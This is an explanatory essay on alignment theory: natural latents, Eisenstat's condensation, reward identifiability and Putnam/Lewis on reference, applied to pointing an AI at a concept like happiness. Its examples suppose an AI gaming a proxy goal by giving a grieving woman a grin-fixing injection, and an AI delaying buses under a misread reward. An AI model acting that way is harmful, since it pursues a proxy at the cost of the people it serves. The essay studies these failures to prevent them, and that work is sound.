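Children learn the word "dog" from a handful of examples, although countless other meanings would fit those examples. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell infer that children must narrow down the possible meanings almost entirely before they hear the word. If an AI had already narrowed the possibilities in the same way, a few labels could be enough to point at a concept inside it. The *natural abstraction hypothesis* holds that very different minds converge on many of the same concepts when they model the same environment. The hypothesis is central to the plan Wentworth discussed in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), for understanding agency in systems as different as bacteria and financial markets.

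The similarities that researchers have observed between trained networks fit this hypothesis, but they don't show which concepts two models are certain to share. Wentworth and Lorell prove a theorem about that.

### A latent that every other explanation determines

Suppose that Alice and Bob both study a woman's messages. X₁ is everything she writes in the morning, and X₂ is everything she writes in the evening. Alice and Bob give the same probability to every combination of morning and evening messages, but they may explain the messages with different latent variables. The only requirement is that each latent accounts for the whole connection between morning and evening. Wentworth and Lorell call this *mediation*:

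P(x₁, x₂ | λ) = P(x₁ | λ) P(x₂ | λ)

If the woman's mood lasts all day and is the only thing that links her messages, it is a mediator. Someone who knows her mood learns nothing more about her evening messages by reading her morning ones.

The second condition is *redundancy*. A variable Λ′ is redundant if anyone can work it out from either observation alone:

Λ′ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

A *natural latent* is a variable that makes the parts of a system independent of one another once its value is known (mediation) and that can be recovered from any one of those parts (redundancy). The colour of a bicycle is redundant across small patches of a photograph of its frame, because each patch shows the colour.

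The main theorem is that every mediator determines every redundant variable. Suppose that Bob's latent is a mediator and Alice's is redundant, and fix any value of Bob's latent. The morning and evening messages are then independent, so what Alice calculates from the morning messages is independent of what she calculates from the evening ones. Yet her two calculations always agree. If a result has probability *p*, the chance of getting it both times is p² by independence and *p* by agreement. These are equal only if *p* is 0 or 1. Alice's latent therefore has only one possible value once Bob's is fixed, so it is a function of his.

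The proof assumes nothing else about Bob's latent, so it may be far more detailed than Alice's and organised completely differently. A natural latent is therefore the smallest mediator, since every other mediator determines it, and also the largest redundant variable, since it determines every other redundant variable. Any two natural latents for the same observations determine each other.

Without further restrictions on Bob, only natural latents come with this guarantee. Suppose that Alice's latent is a mediator and is a function of Bob's, whichever mediator he uses. Bob could use X₁ as his latent, because once he knows the morning messages there is nothing left to learn about them, which makes them trivially independent of the evening ones. Alice's latent must then be a function of X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so her latent must be a function of X₂ as well. Her latent is therefore redundant,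 and since it is also a mediator, it is a natural latent.

### Coins and gases

Few real concepts meet these conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits. The conditional entropy H(A | B) is the average number of bits that someone who knows B still needs in order to learn A. It is zero if B determines A. If Bob's latent leaves a dependence of at most ε₁ bits between the observations, and each observation determines Alice's variable to within ε₂ bits, then

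H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε₁ + 2ε₂

In their worked example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails is in the majority. She then does the same with another 1,000 flips. All biases are equally likely beforehand. The flips are independent given the bias, so the bias is an exact mediator and ε₁ is zero. The second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first, mostly from coins that are nearly fair. By the theorem, the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority. A direct calculation gives about 0.04 bits.

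The majority is nearly redundant but a poor mediator, because it doesn't distinguish a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time from one that lands heads 90 per cent of the time. The two batches share nearly 4 bits of information, and the majority accounts for less than 1 of them. Suppose Carol instead divides the scale from 0 to 1 into ten equal ranges and records which one contains the share of heads. This leaves only about 1 bit of the shared information unexplained, but the batches disagree more often, and the uncertainty rises from 0.058 to about 0.44 bits. Larger batches don't remove this trade-off, because they make Carol's estimates more precise but also reveal finer differences in bias that a mediator would have to record.

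Temperature is Wentworth and Lorell's main physical example. Each small region of a gas in equilibrium contains so many molecules that measuring one region gives a precise estimate of the temperature everywhere, so temperature is approximately redundant. The detailed motions of molecules in distant regions are also approximately independent once the temperature is known. If an AI's latents explain what the regions have in common, they must therefore nearly determine the gas's temperature, even if the AI describes the gas in terms unfamiliar to any physicist.

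They expect something similar in any system where some properties last and the rest soon become random. Such a system's state today and its state much later share only the lasting properties. The error bound worsens as the number of observations grows, so they recommend grouping the data into a few large parts, such as two batches of 500 die rolls instead of 1,000 separate rolls.

### Two signs of happiness with nothing exactly in common

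Many concepts have no such guarantee, even when the data are very simple. Suppose X₁ records whether a woman smiles on a given day, and X₂ records whether she says that she is happy. Each happens on half of all days, and the two agree 90 per cent of the time:

| | Says she is happy | Doesn't say so |
|---|---|---|
| Smiles | 45% | 5% |
| Doesn't smile | 5% | 45% |

A redundant variable must have the same value whether Alice calculates it from the smile or from the statement. All four combinations occur, so its value for "smiles" must equal its value for "says she is happy" and also its value for "doesn't say so". The same applies to "doesn't smile". The variable is therefore the same every day, and a constant can't explain why the two signs usually agree, so no exact natural latent exists.

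Alice can now use the smile as her latent, and Bob can use the statement. Both are mediators, and both models predict the data perfectly. But someone who knows Bob's latent still needs

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

to learn Alice's, which contains only 1 bit in total.

In a third model, she might have a hidden mood, which each sign reflects correctly about 94.7 per cent of the time. The signs would again agree on 90 per cent of days, and this mood is closest to what people mean by happiness. But either sign alone leaves about 0.30 bits of uncertainty about the mood, so even if this model is true, the theorem gives only a weak guarantee that other models determine her mood.

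The guarantee becomes much stronger if her mood produces more signs. With five such signs in the morning and five in the evening, all independent given her mood, either set leaves only about 0.008 bits of uncertainty about it. Any mediator between morning and evening then determines her mood to within about 0.016 bits. This fits the intuition that "tree" is a much easier concept to share than a mood someone hides well, because each part of a forest contains plenty of evidence about what trees are like.

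Wentworth and Lorell originally used a looser condition, in which each observation only has to be as informative about the latent as both together. A coin's bias nearly meets this condition, because two large batches of flips give similar estimates of it, though neither determines it exactly. In a note on the origins of *Natural Latents*, they explain that this version gave much less satisfying guarantees. They conjectured that whenever a latent of the looser kind exists, one of the stricter kind also exists with a comparable error. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* announced a proof, but one step was invalid. *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* later reported counterexamples to a proof step, further failed attempts, and empirical evidence for the conjecture. A new proof came a year later, and a note at the top of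 the original announcement now links to it. The theorem about mediators and redundant variables doesn't depend on the conjecture.

### Filing information where it is needed

A model of the world needs many latents at different scales. Some information concerns all trees, some only oaks, and some a single oak with a broken branch. Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation*, published in 2025, deals with all of these latents at once.

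Demski's (2025) review *Condensation* explains the idea with an information desk. The clerks keep their knowledge in notebooks and tag each notebook with the questions it helps to answer. A visitor may ask several questions at once, and the clerk must fetch every notebook tagged with any of them. The aim is to fetch as little text as possible. Suppose fluid mechanics and population dynamics both use differential equations. If the notebook on each subject has its own chapter on them, the clerk must carry that chapter twice when a visitor asks about both subjects. A separate notebook on differential equations, tagged with both subjects, avoids this. Ordinary data compression minimises only the total length of a file, and the result may be unreadable until someone unpacks all of it. Condensation instead favours a library that keeps shared ideas in their own notebooks.

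In the mathematical version, the questions are a set of given variables X₁, X₂ and so on, and the notebooks are latents. Each latent Y_S carries a label S, the set of given variables to which it contributes. The latents that contribute to a variable must together be enough to reconstruct it. The cost of a question about a group Q of variables is the *conditioned score*:

score(Q) = Σ H(Y_S | every Y_T whose set T contains S and more)

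The sum runs over all latents whose sets overlap Q. The entropies are conditional because a clerk who fetches a specialised notebook always also fetches the more general ones above it, so the specialised notebook needn't repeat their contents. The score is always at least H(X_Q), the number of bits in the answers. If it equals this minimum for every Q, the latents form a *perfect condensation*.

For example, suppose a woman sends three messages in a day. Her mood is good or bad with equal probability, and each message is one of two equally likely phrases for that mood. Each message then contains 2 bits, one for the mood and one for the choice of phrase. The table compares three ways to store them:

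| Question | Bits in the answer | Each message stored separately | Mood shared by all three | Mood shared by messages 1 and 2 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Messages 1 and 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Messages 1 and 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| All three | 4 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Only the model that assigns her mood to all three messages is perfect. The last model also has a latent for mood, but it counts the mood twice whenever a question involves message 3 and one of the others. In condensation, a concept is therefore a piece of information together with the set of things it is about.

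Eisenstat proved a uniqueness result for perfect condensations. If two of them have the same given variables, then for any set S, the latents for S and for all larger sets containing S in one model jointly determine the corresponding collection in the other, and vice versa. Individual latents may still differ. One model might record which phrase the woman used, and another might record a code that identifies the phrase only to someone who knows her mood. But both models contain the same information about her mood and phrase together. If two models are close to perfect, a more general theorem bounds how many bits one collection leaves undetermined in the other. The comparison may need to include a few neighbouring latents, because some of the information may be stored there.

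### When the information will not separate

Perfect condensation requires each given variable to reveal every latent that contributes to it, as each message reveals the mood. This is the redundancy requirement applied at every level, so the smile and the statement cause the same difficulty as before. One model can treat the smile as the shared latent and store, for the statement only, whether the two disagree. Answering a question about the statement then takes 1.47 bits, although the answer contains only 1. Another model can do the reverse and use 0.47 bits more than necessary for the smile.

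Demski notes that some data have no good condensation at all, not even an approximate one. For example, the speaker in the previous section's voice messages was happy if either his words were cheerful or he was being ironic, but not both. If cheerful words and irony are independent and each occurs half the time, no two of the three facts share any information that a latent could store, but any two determine the third. If a model stores each fact separately, it uses 3 bits to answer a question about all three, although 2 would be enough. If it stores two of them in a shared latent for all three, it uses 2 bits to answer a question about any one, although 1 would be enough.

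In work from July 2026, Eisenstat also described a looser standard, *almost perfect condensation*. It requires a latent to be recoverable from enough of the given variables it contributes to, rather than from a single one. If different latents also contribute to sufficiently different sets of given variables, any two models that meet this standard should match latent by latent. He has not yet published a full statement and proof of this result. In his example, a collection of dice have unknown biases, and each observation is the sum of rolls of two dice. With enough observations and varied pairings, every good model has to contain something equivalent to each die's bias. He considers this example artificial and is looking for better ones.

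Pictures of ordinary scenes may not meet even this looser standard. A model of a tree might have one latent for its overall shape and one for the position of each branch. Someone who sees no pixels near a large branch may misjudge the shape of the tree, so the model needs those pixels to recover the shape. But a tree latent that depends on those pixels also depends on the branch. This would hardly matter if the tree were much larger than its branches, but real scenes contain details of every size in between. Counting pixels is also a poor test of whether there are enough, because a hundred pixels close together reveal less about a tree than a hundred scattered ones. Eisenstat suggests requiring instead that the pixels cover the object well, but then someone has to choose what qualifies as good coverage.

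A random walk has no preferred latents. Suppose that a person's mood moves up or down by one unit each minute on the toss of a fair coin. An analyst can divide the day at noon and use the mood at noon as a latent, since morning and afternoon are independent given that value. She can then divide each half again, and so on. Another analyst can start at ten past twelve and get an equally valid model with entirely different latents. The correspondence between the two models is few-to-one instead of one-to-one, because a few of the second analyst's variables together nearly determine each of the first's. After 500 minutes the mood has a standard deviation of about 22 units, but given its values four minutes earlier and four minutes later, the standard deviation is only about 1.4.

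This kind of correspondence may be enough for a pointer, which can combine several internal variables. It is a problem for anyone who expects to find one variable in the AI for each dictionary word.

### How the two theories differ

The agreement between natural latents is a special case of the theorem about condensation. If a natural latent links several observations, a model can assign it to all of them and store the rest of each observation separately. The result is a condensation with at most twice the natural latent's error. Conversely, we can pool all the latents in a condensation that contribute to more than one observation in a group. The pool mediates between those observations, but recovering it may require all but one of them, whereas a natural latent can be recovered from any one.

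| | Natural latents | Condensation |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | One latent that links a few observations | A whole system of latents, from general to specific |
| Noise peculiar to one observation | Left out | Has its own latent |
| Rival models covered | Any that explain the connection between the observations | Those that also organise their information well |
| What matches | The latent as a whole | Groups of latents, or single ones under stricter conditions |

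The last two rows matter most for pointing at happiness. The theorem about natural latents covers far more rival models, but it treats the natural latent as a single block. Suppose the woman's messages share a level of formality as well as a mood. The natural latent then combines both. Two natural latents determine each other, but any invertible function can relate them, so the second might blend mood and formality arbitrarily. This is the most severe kind of ambiguity in the table at the beginning, although it occurs only within the block.

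Alice could avoid this by choosing different observations. Her messages and a photograph of her might have only her mood in common, and the natural latent for that pair would not include formality. Condensation makes such comparisons for all groups of observations at once, so it can separate mood from formality as long as they contribute to different groups. This is similar to the comparisons between classes of documents in the previous section. However, both models have to be good condensations, which nobody trains neural networks to be.

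Demski has two further criticisms of condensation as a model of thinking. It ignores how much computation is needed, so a clerk is allowed to take a thousand years to work out an answer from a notebook. Its rules for fetching notebooks also seem artificial to him. If visitors asked one question at a time, or clerks could decide what to fetch, the clerks could keep a separate notebook with the answer to each question and would have no reason to share concepts. Demski suggests also penalizing storage to restore a reason for sharing, though that would be a different theory.

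Both theories also assume that the two models already divide the world in the same way. Alice and Bob have to agree on what counts as X₁ and X₂, and Demski notes that dividing experience into variables already imposes a conceptual frame. The theorems show how further agreement follows from this initial agreement, but they can't establish it.

### A first experiment

Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, estimates that between one and ten researchers work on these theories full-time. That small number may help explain why tests on trained networks are so rare.

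In an informal experiment from April 2026, one researcher used the condensation score to compare features of small language models, including GPT-2 small. He took features from sparse autoencoders, principal component analysis and random directions, and assigned each feature to the word positions it correlated with. On artificial data with seven planted concepts, the sparse autoencoder achieved 86 per cent of the improvement that the true concepts would give. It also did best on the opening words of children's stories, where one feature detected "once upon a time there was a".

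Principal component analysis did better than the sparse autoencoder on another task, where the model had to recognise which of 50 words had appeared earlier in the text. The sparse autoencoder had used each feature for a single word, so a few features covered only a few of the 50 possibilities. On random excerpts from the web, no method did noticeably better than storing each word separately. This is probably due to the choice of given variables, because the fifth word of one random excerpt has no special relation to the fifth word of another.

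These results suggest that the score measures something sensible, although they depend on many choices, such as how to turn a continuous feature into a yes-or-no variable. They don't test the main claim, that two good condensations of the same data contain the same concepts. One could test this directly by training pairs of sparse autoencoders with different random seeds and checking whether pairs with better scores also agree more.

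### From a guarantee to a pointer

An engineer who wants to point at happiness needs a function from the AI's latents to the human concept. The human concept only has to be redundant, but the AI's latents have to mediate. The engineer can check the redundancy without opening the AI, for instance by testing whether people can tell how happy someone is from either of two separate sources alone. If they can, and if the AI assigns the same probabilities to the two sources as people do and its latents fully explain the connection between the sources, then those latents determine happiness.

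This guarantee ensures that every good model determines the concept, but not that every good model computes it, let alone keeps it in a separate place. The proof that only natural latents qualify relied on Bob's freedom to use X₁ itself as his latent. An AI that kept only the woman's morning messages would therefore satisfy the theorem, because someone could work out her mood by reading them. So would an AI that kept only an encrypted copy. In the first case, the function from the AI's latent to her mood has to interpret the messages, and in the second, nobody could find that function without the key. Such functions resemble the alignment maps that could match any algorithm to any network because the maps did the computation themselves.

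*Natural Latents* acknowledges that agents would still have to work out which words refer to which latents, and that this is hard. It gives two reasons to expect real systems to represent natural latents explicitly. A system that must pass predictions through a narrow channel benefits from the smallest mediator, because it wastes no capacity. A system that must cope with missing or faulty inputs benefits from variables that it can recover from several sources. Both reasons are plausible, but Wentworth and Lorell offer them as intuitions, not theorems. A large network may have enough capacity to keep much more than the minimum, and it may compute a concept only when a task requires it.

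The theorems also do not identify the concept that people have in mind, because any function of a redundant variable is also redundant. If every good model determines the temperature of a room, it also determines whether the room is warmer than 20 degrees and whether it is warmer than 21. Labels are still needed to tell the AI which of these "comfortable" refers to, though there are fewer candidates to distinguish.

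Some things people value may not be redundant at all. The happiness of ghosts, for example, leaves no trace anywhere. The happiness of the man who went missing ten years ago is a less extreme case, because it would affect his letters and his neighbours' memories. The observations in the theorem can be any two parts of the world, so they can include letters and memories that the person who cares about him will never see. But the AI and the people it serves would then have to agree about the probabilities of events that the people cannot check.

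Measuring errors in bits also hides failures in rare cases. Suppose that thieves steal the diamond from the vault once in a thousand days and always fool the camera. The camera then gives no information about thefts, but someone watching it has only about 0.011 bits of uncertainty about whether the diamond is there, because it almost always is. By this measure, the presence of the diamond is nearly redundant between the camera and the vault. The theorem then guarantees that any mediator determines it to within about 0.023 bits, but a model that always predicted the diamond was there would leave only about 0.011 bits of uncertainty.

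## When does the remaining ambiguity spoil a goal?

An engineer may never narrow the candidates for happiness down to one variable, but she may not need to. If every remaining candidate ranks the possible plans in the same order, an AI will do the same things whichever one it pursues. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, state this as a test for reward functions, which assign scores to what an AI does. Let f(R) be the data that a reward function R would produce, and let g(R) be the behaviour that someone wants to derive from it. The ambiguity is harmless if, for any two reward functions,

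f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

The same idea works for latent variables. Let *u* be a goal that scores each outcome by the values of its latents. The goal tolerates an ambiguity class if, for every transformation *m* in the class and any two outcomes *a* and *b*,

u(a) > u(b) exactly when u(m(a)) > u(m(b))

The left side applies the goal to the latents the engineer had in mind, and the right side applies the same formula to the latents the model contains. If she knew *m*, she could rewrite the formula and nothing would go wrong. The test covers the whole ranking of plans because an AI often fails to find the best one, which is why Skalse and colleagues suggest preserving the order of the rest.

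### From a missing name to a missing concept

Suppose a model has two latents, a woman's happiness and her health. The table lists what the engineer must still supply before each goal is safe.

| Ambiguity class | More happiness | More happiness plus health | The better gamble on happiness | More happiness and no other change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering | Which coordinate it is | Nothing | Which coordinate it is | Which coordinate it is |
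| Reordering and rescaling | Also its direction | Both directions and an exchange rate | Also its direction | Also its direction |
| Reordering and bending | Also its direction | The shape of both scales | The shape of its scale | Also its direction |
| Linear mixing | A probe for happiness | A probe for the sum | A probe for happiness | Probes for happiness and health |
| Arbitrary nonlinear mixing | Labels for nearly every case | Labels for nearly every case | Labels for nearly every case | Labels for nearly every case |

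Bending a scale does the most damage to trade-offs. Suppose the goal is happiness plus health, and outcomes are written as (happiness, health). Then (0, 3) scores 3 and beats (2, 0), which scores 2. If the model stores the cube of happiness, (2, 0) becomes (8, 0) and wins. A change of units can also reverse the ranking, but the woman could correct that by saying once how much health she would give up for a unit of happiness. On a bent scale that amount varies, so she would have to answer at many levels.

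Bending the scale can also change how gambles rank, and most real plans are gambles. An even chance of 0 or 3 units of happiness gives 1.5 on average, which is worse than a certain 2. If the units are cubed, the gamble gives 13.5 on average and the certain outcome gives 8. The goal "more happiness" is therefore safe on a bent scale only if the AI knows exactly what its plans will achieve.

Linear mixing doesn't affect choices between gambles once the engineer has a probe, because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. It can still cause harmful side effects. Suppose the model's two latents are the woman's happiness and the sum of her happiness and health. The first latent is exactly what the engineer wanted. But if the engineer tells the AI to raise it by one and leave the second unchanged, the AI has to lower the woman's health by one to keep the sum constant.

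Arbitrary mixing spoils almost every goal. With two or more latents, for any two outcomes there is a smooth invertible map that swaps them, so any goal that prefers one outcome to another fails the test. The goal of keeping everything as it is still passes, because such maps preserve whether two outcomes are identical. Someone who could label nearly every case could still learn the intended ranking directly from the observations, but then the model's latents would contribute nothing.

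### Candidates that agree until the AI acts

The test assumes that the engineer knows the whole ambiguity class, but usually she knows only that several candidates agree on past data. An AI that pursues a goal searches for plans with unusually high scores, and these plans are often unlike anything in the data.

Suppose almost all plans rank the same by happiness as by smiling, but one plan in a thousand produces a permanent grin without any happiness. An AI that pursues smiling will choose such a plan whenever it finds one. If it considers ten plans at random, it has about a 1 per cent chance of finding one. With a thousand plans the chance is 63 per cent, and with ten thousand the AI is almost certain to find one.

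This is a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good guide once people optimize for it. In his clarifications of *The Pointers Problem*, Demski assumes the law and bases the need for accurate pointers on it. He takes it to mean that an approximate value function is almost never good enough. The example supports this for extensive searches but not for short ones, because choosing the best of *N* random plans can make a rare kind of error at most *N* times as likely.

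New situations can also separate candidates without any optimization. Steinhardt's *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* considers models that cannot match the true distribution whatever values their parameters take. One example is a straight line fitted to data from the curve y = x². The best-fitting line has a slope of 1 for x between 0 and 1, 5 for x between 2 and 3, and −5 for x between −3 and −2. More data from the same range would make the estimated slope more precise, but it would still be wrong elsewhere.

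The same thing can happen to a real latent variable. In Steinhardt's example, a model uses records of drink purchases to infer what customers want, but the records leave out the weather. People buy cold drinks on hot days, so the model may attribute their choices to anything in the records that varies with the temperature. It can predict sales well and still be wrong about what customers want, which would matter if the shop changed its prices. Identifiability theorems do not rule out this error, because they apply only when the model has the right form.

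In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth argues that the difficulty is more fundamental, because the human's model may be misspecified too. Engineers can improve the AI's model, but they cannot choose the model in which people formed their goals.

Steinhardt proposes judging a latent variable by how well it supports predictions in many hypothetical situations, including interventions. Any feature of the variable that someone could measure in one of those situations would then have to be right. But nobody observes most of them, so he offers this as a standard to aim for and leaves open how to train a model to meet it.

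There are good reasons to be less pessimistic. A reader of Steinhardt's essay replied that a capable system would not keep fitting a line to an obvious curve but would try other shapes until one fitted. That seems right when the misfit shows up in the data, but not when the data leave out a relevant variable, such as the weather. Many rival candidates are also so contrived that training is unlikely to produce them, and the similarity between independently trained wide networks suggests that training does favour some candidates. Counting every candidate that fits the data therefore exaggerates the danger. However, smiling is not a contrived rival to happiness, and it is probably simpler to represent.

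Broader data can remove such candidates. A few labelled pictures of people who smile through pain, or who hear good news with a straight face, would rule out smiling. But to keep the risk from rising, the engineer has to reduce the remaining disagreement in proportion to the number of plans the AI considers. If better data reduced the disagreement from one plan in a thousand to one in a million, the AI could consider ten thousand plans instead of ten with the same 1 per cent risk.

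### What a person's choices reveal

Engineers often try to infer what someone wants from what she does, instead of asking her to label latent variables. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, they look for a reward function that would explain her behaviour. Skalse and colleagues worked out how much ambiguity different kinds of evidence leave about that function, even with unlimited data.

Some of this ambiguity is harmless for planning. Suppose a woman walks to work through a park. One reward function gives her 10 points for arriving. Another also gives her 5 points for entering the park and takes away 5 when she leaves it. If we ignore any preference for earlier rewards, both give every complete trip the same total. The general form of this change, called *potential shaping*, is

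R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here *s* is the current state, *a* is the action and *s′* is the next state. Φ assigns a number to each state, and γ discounts later rewards. Potential shaping preserves the best policies in every environment, so an AI that plans her route can use either reward function. But someone who reads the reward function as a list of what she enjoys could wrongly conclude that she enjoys the park.

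Other ambiguities become dangerous when the environment changes. Suppose she can take a bus that is on time half the time, or walk, which is worth 4 points to her.

| | Her real reward | A rival that fits her choices |
|---|---|---|
| Bus on time | 10 | 0 |
| Bus late | 0 | 10 |
| Average when half the buses are on time | 5 | 5 |
| Average when 90 per cent are on time | 9 | 1 |

Both reward functions explain why she takes the bus. After the service improves, an AI that had learned the rival reward function would have her walk, or might delay the buses if it could. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If the probabilities of an action's outcomes change, a reward function that fits all the old behaviour can give that action any average value in the new environment. The result requires that rewards can vary with an action's outcome. If the new environment contains very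 different states, the learned reward there depends mostly on the learning method's inductive bias.

Asking her whether she prefers an on-time bus to a late one would expose the rival. In general, comparisons between possible courses of events can reveal more than behaviour, and they reveal most when she makes mistakes. In a common model of human error, the probability that she prefers course 2 to course 1 is

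exp(βG₂) / [exp(βG₁) + exp(βG₂)]

where G₁ and G₂ are the total rewards and β measures how reliable she is. If β is 1 and she chooses course 2 about 73 per cent of the time, it is worth 1 point more to her. If she never made mistakes, her answers would give only an order, like happiness on a bent scale, and an AI could misjudge gambles. This advantage of noisy answers depends on knowing the exact form of the noise, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that real people are unlikely to fit such models perfectly.

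They also prove that combining two sources of evidence leaves less ambiguity than either one alone, as long as neither contains all the information in the other. But most of the sources they studied leave similar ambiguities within a single environment. Their results suggest that observing people in several environments would help more. For example, watching the woman in a city with punctual buses would show that she doesn't hope for delays.

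A preference for simple explanations is not enough to choose among reward functions. Demski cites a result by Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, showing that a learner considering only simple explanations can easily learn the exact opposite of someone's values. A man who orders tea may want tea and choose well, or he may want to avoid tea and choose as badly as possible. Both explanations predict every order he places, and the second needs little more than a change of sign. People almost never consider the second explanation, so Armstrong infers that they rely on prior knowledge about one another, and he proposes giving an AI that knowledge. A language model has probably absorbed much of it from human writing, so it is unlikely to get someone's values exactly backwards, but it could still make a subtler mistake about what they want.

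Decision theorists have proved that an agent's preferences can determine its utility function almost uniquely, but their proofs require far more choices than anyone makes. Demski's example is Leonard Savage's theorem, which requires preferences over every conceivable way of assigning outcomes to states of the world. Many of those assignments are nonsensical, so no record of real behaviour could contain them.

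### Would the same argument apply to people?

These arguments might seem to apply equally to people, who learn the word "happy" from limited evidence. Some philosophers have even argued that no evidence could settle what any word refers to. If people still manage to pursue one another's happiness, the arguments may be less worrying for AI than they look.

Quine (1975), in *On empirically equivalent systems of the world*, considered whether every scientific theory has a rival that fits all the same observations but contradicts it. Johannesson (2022) explains in *Quine's Underdetermination Thesis* that a rival does not count if it is merely the same theory in different words, and that Quine left the question open. For models with independent latents, the theorem by Locatello and colleagues guarantees rivals with scrambled latents. But many of these may be the same theory in different words,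 since anyone who knows the transformation can translate every statement about one set of latents into a statement about the other. A scientist who only wants predictions can ignore the difference, but an engineer who writes a goal over one coordinate can't, because she doesn't know which translation to apply.

Putnam, in *Realism and Reason* (1977), made a related argument about language. PhilPapers' *The Model-Theoretic Argument* describes its simplest form, which shuffles all the objects in the world. Suppose the shuffle pairs a cat named Nana with a cherry. If every word now applies to the partners of the things it used to apply to, "Nana is a cat" remains true, because "Nana" refers to the cherry and "cat" applies to it. All other sentences keep their truth values too. Scrambling a latent variable model works the same way, by transforming the latents and adjusting the mixing function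 to compensate. Putnam thought it absurd that "cat" might refer to cherries, and he used this result to attack metaphysical realism, which holds that even an ideal theory could be false.

An obvious reply is that "cat" refers to cats because cats, not cherries, cause people to use the word. Putnam answers that this is just more theory, because the shuffle can reinterpret "cause" as well. Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, rejects this answer. If causes determine what words refer to, then an interpretation has to respect the actual causes, not just make the sentence "causes determine what words refer to" come out true.

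The same distinction arises in practice in machine learning. Adding a careful definition of happiness to an AI's training text gives the AI more text to interpret. An engineer can constrain the AI's concepts directly by changing the architecture so that the network can represent some variables more easily than others. This constraint applies whether or not the AI has a theory of its own architecture.

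Lewis was inclined to favour a constraint based on the things words might refer to. Some groupings, such as silver things, follow real similarities in nature, while others are arbitrary, such as his coffee, the ink in a sentence, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe. He thought more natural candidates are more *eligible* to be meant, and that the correct interpretation balances eligibility against how much of what people say comes out true. Philosophers often call this idea reference magnetism. *Against Magnetism* (2013) argues that there is no evidence Lewis ever endorsed it as a theory of meaning, and that his own account of language gives good reasons against it.

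Eligibility resembles an inductive bias and has the same limitation. It rules out cherries but probably not smiles. Lewis measured a thing's eligibility by the length of its definition in terms of fundamental physics, and facial movements may be easier to define that way than a feeling. Some concepts might also be easy for a trained network to represent even though they are not eligible by Lewis's standard, or people never use them.

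The invariance test helps to separate harmless ambiguities from dangerous ones. Putnam's shuffle passes because it reinterprets every word at once and leaves everyone's behaviour unchanged, so someone who asks for a cat still gets a cat. The ambiguity between happiness and smiling fails the test because the two goals favour different plans.

Some of the philosophers' examples of ambiguity can matter for one goal and not for another. Quine pointed out that whenever a rabbit is present, so is a *rabbit-stage*, which is the rabbit during one period of its life. Lewis thought that rabbit-stages are only a little less eligible than rabbits, if at all. The difference doesn't matter to someone who wants the rabbit out of her garden, but it can matter if she asks an AI to breed as many rabbits as possible. Ten rabbits that live for one year each outnumber five that live for three years each, but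 if each year of a rabbit's life counts as one stage, the ten rabbits provide only ten stages and the five provide fifteen.

Lewis accepted that moderate indeterminacy of this kind will remain, and gave Newton's word "mass" as an example. Relativity has two quantities that fit the word about equally well, one that stays constant and one that grows with speed. They differ by 0.5 per cent at a tenth of the speed of light, but by a factor of about 2.3 at nine tenths. The ambiguity was harmless for Newton because nothing he measured moved nearly that fast. There may be no fact about which quantity he meant. A reader of Demski's essay made a similar point about human values. The reader found it odd to speak of an approximate value function when there may be no exact one to approximate.

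The comparison with people therefore rebuts any argument that non-uniqueness is dangerous in itself. It is less reassuring about goals whose candidate meanings diverge in extreme conditions. People disagree about whether happiness means a good mood or satisfaction with life, but they can usually ask each other what they mean, and they rarely have the power to push either one to an extreme.

### Acting without choosing a candidate

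One way to avoid the problem is to do without a pointer. Demski mentions that an AI could follow policies people expect to have good results, even if it doesn't track the variables they have in mind. Such an AI could treat the symptoms of depression without having a concept of depression. But it would then be optimizing for people's expectations, and Demski warns that the plans that look best to people may not be the best ones.

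Another approach keeps all the candidates and looks for a plan that does well under each. Suppose an AI wants to help a grieving woman, but it doesn't know whether its instructions refer to happiness or smiling:

| Plan | Happiness | Smiling |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Invite a friend | 4 | 3 |
| Arrange grief counselling | 8 | −2 |
| Give an injection that fixes her face in a grin | −5 | 10 |

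An AI that maximized the lower of its two scores would invite the friend. This avoids the injection, but if the instructions meant happiness, it achieves only half as much as counselling would have. Averaging the two scores also favours the friend, but only because of the units. If the AI measured smiling in units a tenth as large, the injection's average would rise to 47.5, the highest of the three. The ranking by average therefore depends on the relative size of the units, which is left open because the variables can be rescaled.

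A unanimity rule avoids this difficulty because it needs only each candidate's ranking of the plans. The AI would act only if a plan ranked above doing nothing under every candidate. For happiness and health on bent scales, it could make any change that improved both, but it could not trade one for the other. The rule becomes more restrictive as the number of candidates grows. If each of twenty candidates independently ranked a good plan above doing nothing 90 per cent of the time, all twenty would do so only about 12 per cent of the time. With arbitrary mixing, every change would rank below doing nothing under at least one candidate, so the AI would never act.

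The AI could instead ask a person whenever the candidates disagree. This takes time, and it helps only with questions that people can answer. Engineers could also limit how many plans the AI considers, which reduces the chance of finding a plan like the permanent grin but also the chance of finding an unusually good treatment. Doing nothing is not always safe, for example when a patient is getting worse while the AI waits for agreement.

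All of these rules require the candidates to include the intended concept, or at least one that would give the same bad plans low scores. Engineers might train fifty probes for happiness on the same photographs and find that they agree on almost every new picture. But if happy people smile in all of the training photographs and unhappy people do not, every probe may have learned to detect smiling, and all fifty would then give the injection a high score.
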